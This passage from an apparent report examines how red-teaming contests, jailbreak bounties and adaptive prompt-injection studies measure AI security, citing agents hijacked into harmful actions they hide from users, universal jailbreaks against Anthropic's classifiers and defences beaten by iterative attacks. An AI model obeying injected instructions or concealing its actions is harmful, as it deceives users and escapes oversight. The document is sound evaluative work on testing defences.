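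The definition of a successful attack matters as much. In the contest on hidden hijacking, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases it also hid the action from the user. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in about 24% of the cases where it carried it out, which, combined with its overall score, implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini as against Claude when the action had to stay hidden, but only about 8 times as often when the action alone counted. A company whose agents can transfer money would care about the action whether or not the user found out afterwards.

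Counting the scenarios that anyone managed to break also helps show whether a model's weaknesses are concentrated in certain situations. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If the 12,000 or so attempts against it had been spread evenly, with a 0.5% chance of success everywhere, they would probably have broken it in about 30. Its weaknesses were apparently concentrated in certain situations, although uneven effort could explain part of the difference. A customer would want to know which situations those were. In 2025 this measure couldn't distinguish between models, because every model had failed in every scenario.

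Overall rates also depend on the mix of scenarios. In 2025, attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. Giving the two kinds equal weight would have raised the overall rate from 12.7% to 16.4% without any change in the models. Comparing the 27.1% with the later contest's range of 0.5% to 8.5% would not show that agents had improved, because the later contest used a different denominator, required concealment and gave the agent only one turn.

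### When the judge is wrong

The contest on hidden hijacking used two kinds of judge. A program, which Dziemian and colleagues call the tool judge, checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model, the prompt judge, scored the final turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealment. To pass, an attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the language model.

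Requiring two judges to agree that an attack succeeded reduces how many failed attacks are counted as successes. If each judge wrongly passed 5% of failed attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, both would pass only 0.25% of them. The requirement also means more real successes are rejected, because either judge can reject one.

When real successes are rare, even a small rate of judging errors can greatly inflate the reported success rate. Suppose that attackers make 100,000 attempts on a model and 500 succeed, a rate of 0.5%. The judge correctly marks all 500 as successes but also passes 1% of the 99,500 failures, which adds 995 false successes. The reported rate is then 1,495 in 100,000, or about 1.5%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

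The same judge would barely affect the score of a weak model. If the model's true rate were 8.5%, its reported rate would be about 9.4%. The weak model is really 17 times as easy to break as the strong one, but it would look only about 6 times as easy. Judging errors of this kind make the best models look easier to break than they are, and they make it hard to rank two strong models.

The judges can have wrongly passed at most 0.5% of the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or its published score would have been higher. But that error rate would be enough to account for all of its 60 or so recorded breaks. The reruns suggest that most of these breaks were real. Random judging errors would seldom recur, but attacks that had beaten this model usually worked again, and they succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The reruns can't rule out attacks that reliably fool the judges.

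Contestants do look for ways to satisfy the judges without achieving the goal. Zou and colleagues checked some of the 2025 submissions by hand and found several that did this. In one scenario, the goal was to make the agent speak French, which its rules forbade. A contestant had it repeat a French word that is nearly the same in English a hundred times. In another, the agent had to knowingly overcharge for insulin. A contestant persuaded it that the vials were ten times stronger than usual, which made the price seem fair. Others put the forbidden content into their own request in disguised form and had the agent return it.

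A judge's error rate on ordinary conversations is a poor guide to its error rate in such a contest, because people who are paid for each break will keep exploiting any mistake that earns them money. Zou and colleagues recommend stronger judges and more testing of the rules before a contest begins. They used a stricter judge to choose attacks to replay, so the replay set should contain fewer false successes than the contest totals.

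### Whether the ranking can be trusted

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons or poor measurements. A contest makes comparison easier by applying the same rules and judges to every model, but the models may still face different attacks because contestants choose which model to attack and when to give up.

A model's score in a contest, the share of attempts that break it, depends partly on who makes the attempts. For example, two models could be equally robust, with skilled contestants breaking either one in 10% of attempts and everyone else in 1%. If skilled contestants make 5% of the attempts on the first model, its score is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%. If they make 20% of the attempts on the second, its score is 2.8%, almost twice as high, even though it is no easier to break.

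Skill and effort were very uneven in the contest on hidden hijacking. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this but give reasons for ranking the models anyway. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. The ranking also stayed largely stable throughout the contest. And every model except GPT-5.1, which was added halfway through, received at least as many attempts as contestants had needed to find effective strategies against several of the weaker models.

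These arguments are stronger for large differences than for small ones. Counting attackers gives a contestant who made three attempts the same weight as one who made three thousand, so similar numbers of attackers don't guarantee similar skill. A stable order shows that luck didn't decide the ranking, but the order would also be stable if the best attackers consistently preferred certain models. Differences in attackers alone seem unlikely to produce a 17-fold gap between the top and bottom models, but they could easily produce the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.3%.

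The organisers also tested Haiku and Sonnet under different conditions. They switched off step-by-step reasoning on most models, including Sonnet, to be fair to those that lack it, but left it on for Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model. When they replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. If reasoning helps Claude models in the same way, Haiku looks more resistant to attack relative to Sonnet than it would if both had run with the same setting. Sonnet's score also doesn't measure the risk for customers who use it with reasoning on.

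The organisers also asked developers to turn off any filters they normally run around their models. This makes sense in a study of the models themselves, but it means the results don't reflect the protection that a developer's filters provide. The models also didn't all face the same scenarios. Three couldn't process images, so they skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. Attackers broke Gemini in 16.2% of attempts in those scenarios and 8.9% of attempts in the tool-use scenarios. Gemini would still have ranked last without the computer-use scenarios, though by a smaller margin.

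When a model joins a contest late, attackers have already practised on the others. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against OpenAI's o3 in 2025. GPT-5.1 joined the next contest late too, so contestants attacked it only in the second wave of scenarios, which may have been easier or harder than the first.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model, which removes differences in how much effort attackers put into each one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of them, and the Claude models again did best overall, followed by xAI's Grok 4 and the GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the contest, failed against 45%, but Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse.

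The replay is also biased, because its attacks came from whichever models contestants had managed to break. It included 344 attacks that had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and each model was also tested on the attacks that had already broken it. Attacks developed on strong models tend to work on weak ones, but the reverse is rare. For example, none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A collection taken mostly from weak models will therefore make strong models look better than a collection taken from strong ones would.

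The contest and the replay have different faults, so findings that appear in both are more credible. Both support the claim that the Claude and GPT models of that generation resisted these attacks better than most of the others. They don't settle which model was worst or how models with close scores rank. The paper's confidence intervals don't help much with these questions, because they are about as narrow as they would be if every attempt were independent, even though many attempts came from the same people. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

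A future contest could compare models more fairly by assigning contestants to them at random and giving each person the same number of attempts on each model. But these rules would stop good attackers from following up whatever looks promising, as they naturally do.

### Why the successes kept coming

The number of successful attacks on each model, even the most robust ones, rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The rise should have slowed if contestants were exhausting a short list of weaknesses, so the contest ended because time ran out, while attackers still had ideas.

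The total number of successful attacks in a contest reflects turnout more than the models' weakness. A contest with twice as many attempts would probably have found about twice as many successful attacks on the same models. Readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret an organiser's claim of thousands of breaks.

Twice as many successful attacks wouldn't necessarily mean twice as many different weaknesses. The organisers removed exact duplicates but counted an attack with one changed word as new. Dziemian and colleagues looked for nearly identical successful attacks and found a family of 63, all from one contestant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. For some models, the line became steeper around the time contestants found such attacks and began reusing them.

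*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which this kind of repetition affected training. Agents trained on more prompt-injection attacks became easier to hijack, and a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. If so, a developer that buys a contest's data should check how many distinct methods it contains before considering the number of attacks.

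A straight line can also result from two opposite trends. Contestants probably improved with practice, while the easy tricks in each scenario ran out. New scenarios between waves then gave everyone new tricks to find. It would therefore be risky to extend the line to a single product that faces the same attackers for a year.

### Sponsors, sellers and contestants

AISI and several developers, including developers whose models took part, sponsored both contests. Anthropic proposed the contest on hidden hijacking and made suggestions about its design, and Anthropic's models did best in it. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-authored the paper, as did staff of the British and American government institutes.

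There is good reason not to assume that the sponsors skewed the results, because contestants couldn't see which models they were attacking, programs did much of the judging, and both government institutes received the full data. A sponsor could have more influence before a contest starts, when the organisers decide which scenarios to include, what counts as a success and whether models may reason. Those decisions can favour a company unintentionally, since a developer naturally suggests the dangers it has been thinking about, which are likely to be the ones it has trained its models to resist.

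After the contest on hidden hijacking, each participating developer also received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a developer's better score in the next round may partly reflect practice on those attacks. Organisers therefore need new scenarios to test whether the improvement extends beyond them. Dziemian and colleagues say they will try to supply new scenarios in recurring contests.

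Gray Swan has a commercial interest both in models failing and in models doing well. It sells security products, and a contest in which every model fails is good advertising for them. Dziemian (2026), announcing the results for the company in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, wrote that "no model came out clean", which the data support. But Gray Swan also ranks its own customers, since it tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Its tracker also lists a result for a version of the Nemotron model that carries the company's own name, "Gray Swan Cygnet".

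### The later rounds of 2026

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with a challenge called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize money of the earlier contest on hidden hijacking. Kahn reported that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November.

Another contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November and covered 24 models. Gray Swan reported success rates per attempt ranging from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The earlier contest had a similar range, 0.5% to 8.5%, but the differences are not evidence that models had become safer or more dangerous, because the models, scenarios and contestants had all changed.

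Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for attacking models. The platform's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested.

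Falling success rates could therefore mean that models have become more robust, that fewer good attackers are taking part, or both. Fredrikson says, plausibly, that developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024. In the first contest, in September 2024, attackers broke some open Chinese models within minutes, while the better-protected American ones took many hours but usually no more than about a day. To tell these explanations apart, organisers could include an old model in each new contest. If attackers broke it less often than before, their performance must have declined.

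Most entrants have never broken a system. In the tracker's figures, which cover 5.7 million messages, 1,179 of 4,508 participants succeeded. When a company advertises how many people attacked its product, it is mostly counting people who would also have failed against many other products.

Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with the protections removed. The participants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements, and outsiders learn the results only if somebody chooses to publish them.

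### Contests with broader questions and human judges

Gray Swan's contests test whether an agent does a specified thing, which a program can often check. Other public events have tested for bias, misinformation or deception, and people usually have to decide whether those attacks succeeded.

In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Each had up to 50 minutes and could choose among 21 challenges, from extracting a hidden credit card number to producing political misinformation. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the event, later published a report on more than 17,000 of the conversations. Human graders assessed the submissions and could recognise tricks that met the wording of a challenge but not its intent, which the automated judges in Gray Swan's 2025 contest sometimes missed. But 50 minutes is very little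 time for a serious attack, and many participants had never tried one. The event was therefore better suited to showing how many kinds of failure ordinary people could find than how long a model could withstand an expert.

The organisers changed the format for the 2024 event, which *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes. 495 participants examined one open model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn a cash bounty, they had to show that the model's documentation failed to describe its purposes, abilities or hazards properly. A panel from the institute's safety programme judged the reports. One bad answer from a model may mean little, since its developer may already have warned that such answers sometimes occur. Comparing the model's behaviour with the developer's description makes it clearer what counts as a flaw, although a developer could make flaws harder to prove by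 promising very little. When the developer's staff judge the reports, the people who best understand the model also help decide whether they made mistakes.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence on a late 2024 challenge to find cultural bias in AI models. Participants from nine Asian countries tested four models in English and in regional languages. A human or automated judge in California may not notice a stereotype about an ethnic group or region that is obvious to people who live there, so this kind of contest can reveal failures that an English-language event would miss. Comparing success rates between countries is harder, because each country had its own attackers, judges and idea of what is offensive. A high rate in one language could mean that the model is more biased in that language or that its testers were more alert.

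In August 2025, OpenAI and the data-science platform Kaggle offered $500,000 for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had just released for anyone to download. The organisers wanted examples of subtle misbehaviour such as deception, sabotage and cheating on tasks. Each team could submit up to five findings, with enough material for others to reproduce them, and a panel of experts judged them on criteria such as severity and novelty. Contestants could run the model on their own machines, so nobody could count all their attempts, and the contest produced no attack success rate.

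The panel judging the gpt-oss-20b contest had reason to value one new, reproducible weakness above many variations on an old one. This approach avoids the repetition that inflates totals in contests that pay for each break. But a list of prize-winning flaws can't show whether gpt-oss-20b is safer or more dangerous than any other model, because nobody searched the others in the same way. A company like Larkspur would need a contest like Gray Swan's to support a claim that its assistant beats its rivals, and would still face the difficulties of comparison that such contests involve. It would probably learn more about what to fix from a contest judged on the quality of the findings.

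## Bounties and contests that test one defence

A company can also offer a prize to anyone who breaks a single system. Long before there were language models, sellers of encryption products concluded from unclaimed prizes that their products were secure. A well-known criticism of this reasoning dates from 1998.

### Schneier's objections

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives three reasons why an unclaimed prize proves little.

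He thinks the rules are usually unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key, and count any weakness as a finding. Contest organisers tend to hide the method and define winning narrowly. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize for reading it. Nobody won, but cryptographers repeatedly broke the cipher itself.

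Nobody controls how participants in a bounty or contest analyse the defence. Ten people who each spend 100 hours on it may all try the same attacks, and they may lack the necessary skill.

The third reason is economic. At $125 an hour, which Schneier considered a conservative rate for a competent analyst, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work. A contestant who finds nothing, or who finds the flaw second, gets no money. Prizes have not always grown since then. In November 2026 the security company Cato Networks offered $10,000 to anyone who could hack its tool for protecting AI agents, according to Cawley (2026).

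A reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Re* (1998), added that a successful attacker may say nothing, wait for the product to ship and then exploit the flaw for far more than the prize.

Schneier made an exception for the RSA factoring challenges, which he thought were fair and useful because researchers already wanted to work on factoring. He was also offering $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, his own team's cipher, with the design fully public and no fixed definition of winning. He thought a system should be judged by how much competent analysis it has received, which a contest may or may not increase.

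### Anthropic's bounty and its public demonstration

Anthropic ran two tests of Constitutional Classifiers, with different results. These programs check what users send to a model and what the model writes back, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for invited attackers. Anthropic's blog post on the same research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), covers both the bounty and a later public demonstration.

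| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | A prototype that refused many harmless requests | A revised version that refused few |
| Duration | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Attackers | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on all four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
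| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four people passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

In the bounty, no single attack got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unguarded model's answers, no participant got answers to more than six questions. One report looked successful at first, but an error in the surrounding software had let participants see some text after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair in a study of the method, but a company that had installed the whole system would have been just as exposed as if the classifiers had failed.

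The prototype was too expensive to run and refused too many requests to be practical, so Anthropic trained a cheaper version. This version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and used 23.7% more computing power than the model without classifiers. When Anthropic published the research, its evidence that this version resisted attack came from 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. The bounty was evidence about the prototype, so a reader who applied its result to the cheaper version would have been relying on Anthropic's judgement that the two were similarly robust.

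The demonstration tested that judgement. The revised system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic decided that one had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including prizes for two who hadn't qualified under the original terms.

The prototype may well have been stronger than the revised defence, but attackers spent too few hours on it for these results to show this. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at random, at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a bounty of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time. By the 3/n bound, the bounty's result is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 1,570 hours.

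Schneier's objection about incentives is only half right here. The $55,000 works out at about $15 per hour that participants spent, far below his rate of $125 in 1998 dollars, and Anthropic offered no prize for the first two days, but people still took part. Attacking a famous model is fun and brings prestige, motives that Schneier also recognised, but a little-known company like Larkspur couldn't count on them.

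The rules were much fairer than FEAL's. Participants could send as many messages as they liked, an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But the definition of winning was still narrow. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so hundreds would have won if one sufficiently detailed answer had been enough. Sharma and colleagues defend the stricter standard with a threat model in which a novice who wants to build a weapon needs detailed help with nearly every step and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An occasional lapse gives that person little help. The demonstration's headline result has little bearing on the threat from an expert who is missing one step.

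The grader was a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from an unguarded model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but Anthropic found that a second run would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic also regraded the work of two people who had stopped one question short of the end.

### Later versions and later bounties

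For later versions, Anthropic reported how often attackers succeeded as well as whether any did. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are single attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries to a system of the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to a new design, less than half the rate.

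This partly answers Schneier's complaint about uncontrolled analysis, since it adjusts for the amount of effort. With so few successes, however, luck could explain the difference. If the two designs were equally easy to break, the new one would still do this well about a quarter of the time. The new system also took longer to break, but there is even less data on this. The four universal jailbreaks of the older system took an average of 27 hours by the finders' own estimates, while the only one for the new system took 100.

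Anthropic then built a version of the new design that uses less compute and opened it to bounty hunters, who sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Few companies publish a fact like this about their own bounty, and it shows that an unclaimed prize can be weak evidence that a system is secure.

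The most recent system in the paper flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, less than half the effort that went into the 2025 demonstration, without finding an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. If the new system had been as easy to break as the one in the demonstration, it would still have had about a 63% chance of surviving 1,700 hours. The rate at which attackers found lesser flaws is better evidence of progress, and it was the lowest of any version Cunningham and colleagues tested.

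Prizes have also become larger. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets answers to a set of biological questions. At Schneier's rate, the maximum would pay for 280 hours, roughly ten times as long as successful attackers reported working on the older system. But most hunters find nothing, and Anthropic decides what qualifies at its "sole criteria and discretion", the arrangement that made cryptographers distrust contest sponsors. OpenAI ran similar bounties in 2025 for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten biological and chemical questions. Anthropic's payment for each new jailbreak keeps hunters looking even if they suspect that somebody is ahead, whereas a prize for the first finder gives them a reason to stop.

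Some organisers restrict the attackers' tools. Huntr's *Inside Job*, a 2026 contest that offered $15,000 for getting three AI agents to reveal secrets, had one hard rule, "Humans only". The rule keeps the contest fair, but it excludes the kind of automated help that Anthropic's outside experts used, and criminals won't follow it.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Black challenge tested systems closer to those customers use. The models in the earlier contest on hidden hijacking ran without their developers' filters, whereas every model on the relaunched public platform has its guardrails on, as Kahn reports. Reflection, one of the challenge's sponsors, describes the targets as "production agent harnesses" in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection wrote the report while the challenge was still running, and lists the challenge among the outside assurance for its Beam model.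 Entering a contest shows some confidence, but customers can't judge Beam's security from the challenge until they see how often attackers broke the model.

### Contests in which defences compete

In other contests, contestants both build and attack the defences. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference, each team built a defence to protect a secret that organisers had placed in a model's instructions, then attacked the other teams' defences. The attackers produced more than 137,000 conversations and got past every defence at least once.

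Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which began later that year, tested defences that the organisers had chosen. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, escape detection and make the assistant send a specified message. The 839 participants submitted about 208,000 different attacks. Because an attack had to pass every step, the success rate measures the security of the whole system, and a low rate doesn't show which part stopped the attacks.

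Amazon's contest went furthest in trying to score both sides fairly. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes a series of tournaments between ten university teams. Five teams built bots that tried to obtain malicious or insecure code, and five built coding assistants that were supposed to refuse to provide it. In each tournament, each bot held 200 conversations of at most five prompts with each assistant, so every assistant faced 1,000 scored conversations. Software checked for insecure code, and three cybersecurity experts voted on whether an assistant had helped with a malicious request.

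To discourage attacking teams from repeating one trick, Sahai and colleagues reduced a team's score if its successful attacks were too similar. A defending team could also have cheated by building an assistant that refuses everything, so they tested each assistant on ordinary tasks it hadn't seen and cut its defence score "aggressively" if it had become less useful than the original model.

The winner can depend on how steeply the organisers cut the score for lost usefulness. Suppose one assistant resists 95% of attacks and keeps 90% of its usefulness, while another resists 90% and keeps 94%. If the organisers multiply the two figures, the first assistant wins by 0.855 to 0.846. If they square the usefulness before multiplying, the second wins by 0.795 to 0.770. Neither formula is wrong, since a bank might prefer the first assistant and a software company the second. A buyer therefore needs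 to see separate scores for security and usefulness.

The judging rules also affect the balance. Amazon counted any code given in reply to a malicious request as a successful attack, even if the code was harmless, so that the experts didn't have to read every snippet. An assistant would therefore lose the point for offering a safe alternative in code, but not for refusing.

Amazon ranked each defender by its average result against the five bots, which can hide a serious weakness. An assistant that four bots broke 2% of the time and the fifth broke 40% of the time would average 9.6% and rank just ahead of one that every bot broke 10% of the time, even though attackers in real use would copy the fifth bot.

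The winner may simply be the least broken entry, because the contest shows only that its defence did better than the other entrants' against the contest's bots and under its limits. The bots had to write in English or readable code and had no access to the assistants' internal parameters. From the second tournament onward, they got 200 unscored conversations in which to probe each opponent. Sahai and colleagues didn't let teams adjust their bots by hand between the probing and the scored round. An attacker who could spend a month studying the winning assistant would be much harder to defend against.

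### Testing defences again with adaptive attacks

Researchers learned how much this matters from earlier attacks that used adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a program misidentifies them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on the same effect, which mainly made standard attacks fail, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences. The designers of most of those had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but not hard enough.

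Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. These defences add instructions to the model's prompt, retrain the model, filter text, or rely on information hidden from the attacker. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of them. The researchers tailored attacks to each defence and got success rates above 90% against most of them.

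For seven of the defences, they tested agents on simulated office and travel tasks from a benchmark called AgentDojo. In their adaptive attack, a program generated a text, checked the agent's response and revised the text, up to 800 times. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
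|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard held up best, but it roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. MELON stopped every fixed attack but almost no adaptive ones. The remaining five defences did no better. For instance, fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against it and every time against Circuit Breakers.

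The results also depend on the underlying model. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who used that attack to test any of these seven defences on GPT-5 Mini would have reported a perfect score and might have credited the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, and between 47% and 81% of the time when it had a defence. The 47% was with Spotlighting, which may therefore have helped GPT-5 Mini, although it did almost nothing for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test this.

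The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios attacked by both people and the automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of contestants took part and the search had only one run per scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

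Contest success rates were a poor guide to whether a defence helped. Contestants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without PromptGuard, and 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the defence, compared with 9.3% without it. This is probably because different people attempted the two challenges, or because they used better attacks on one of them. It is unlikely that PromptGuard made the model easier to hijack.

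Developers still publish results for fixed attacks, though some now explain the limits. In its own tests, Reflection added a short policy to Beam's instructions telling the agent to ignore commands in material it reads. The success rate of a fixed attack fell from 3.1% to 0.3% on one benchmark and from 3.6% to zero on another. Reflection states that these figures don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt. This caution is justified because Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also work by changing the prompt, and Nasr and colleagues recorded success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks against them. Reflection also paid Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated, adaptive attacker that had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few prompt-injection attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different agent software, so its test doesn't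 show how well Reflection's policy would have worked against that attacker.

### Costs, bans and real attackers

A defender can argue that these tests are unrealistically harsh. Nasr and colleagues say they were studying whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Real attackers pay for their computing and risk losing their accounts. Anthropic similarly says of its demonstration that, outside a contest, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers when someone got through. A would-be weapon maker would also have no grader and would have to check an answer by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult.

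How much banning attackers' accounts helps depends on how many attempts an attack takes. The bounty hunters who attacked Anthropic's older classifiers needed about 53,000 queries for each serious success. If someone sent even a fraction of those from one account, the company would have many chances to notice. Against Gemini with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 queries, one more than with no defence, so an attacker could finish before any reasonable system of bans took effect.

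How much a bounty or contest shows about a defence depends partly on where attackers can practise. A company can watch people probe a service it hosts, although they may spread their attempts over many accounts. If they can download a filter and run it on their own computers, the company can't see their attempts.

Attackers also differ in the feedback they get. A novice with instructions for a nerve agent may never learn whether the instructions are correct, but someone who hijacks an email assistant to steal a file finds out as soon as the file arrives. The reply is therefore fairly strong for Anthropic's classifiers and much weaker for an assistant like Larkspur's. If Larkspur wants to rely on bans, its test should let attackers adapt as much as they like while its monitoring team tries to catch and ban them.

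## Privacy prizes and privacy competitions

A company that publishes disguised data may never learn that someone has recovered the original data. It can support a privacy claim with a mathematical proof or with evidence that capable attackers tried and failed. In 2020, Bell Labs gave a prize to a scheme that had no such proof and that attackers had already broken.

### InstaHide and the Bell Labs Prize

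Hospitals that train a shared model on their patients' scans would rather not show the scans to one another. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed disguising each image before training. The method mixes a private image with another private image and several public ones, giving each a random weight. The mixed image is a list of numbers, some of them negative because the images were rescaled, and InstaHide flips the sign of each number with a probability of one half.

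Suppose the private image has a weight of 0.4 and the other images have a combined weight of 0.6. If a pixel has the value 0.5 in the private image and averages −0.9 across the others, the mixture is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.9) = −0.34, and the encoded image contains either −0.34 or 0.34. InstaHide mixes the labels with the same weights, which lets a model learn from the result. It makes a new encoding of every image for each pass through the training data.

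Huang and colleagues reported only a minor loss of accuracy. They argued that recovering an image would require solving a hard computational problem, and the attacks they tried recovered vague versions at best. In the *InstaHide Challenge* (2020), they invited others to recover 100 undisclosed images from 5,000 encodings. Each encoding mixed two of these private images with four public ones.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge in three steps:

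1. They ignored the signs. In the example above, the encoded pixel has the size 0.34 whichever way the sign falls, so the random flips hide nothing except the original sign.
2. They trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings share a private image, which it did with 91% accuracy. Each private image appears in about 100 of the 5,000 encodings, and the network's judgements let them work out which ones.
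3. They searched for the 100 images that would best explain all the encodings, treating the public images as random noise. The noise differs from one encoding to the next, while the private image stays the same.

The attack recovered close copies of all 100 images. The challenge's leaderboard lists ten hours of preparation, followed by a running time of two hours on a graphics processor and two on an ordinary processor. A separate attack exploited a predictable random number generator, an implementation mistake that Huang and colleagues could fix without changing the method.

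According to Carlini's *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (2020), his team sent the InstaHide team a draft of the attack on 3 November and working code for the random-number attack on 10 November. Nokia Bell Labs announced the $50,000 second prize on 3 December. Carlini published his criticism two days later and at first faulted the InstaHide team for not withdrawing. He then added a correction saying that the team had told the prize committee about the attack and the committee had made the award anyway.

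Carlini's main complaint is that the InstaHide paper never defined privacy, so nobody could have shown its privacy claim to be false until the challenge appeared four months later. He also objects to the paper's theorem, which shows that some possible images would be hard to recover but doesn't cover ordinary photographs. After the attack, Sanjeev Arora, the paper's senior author, wrote that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA". Carlini calls this moving the goalposts, since the paper hadn't mentioned this limit. He praises the first author's experiments and code as careful work.

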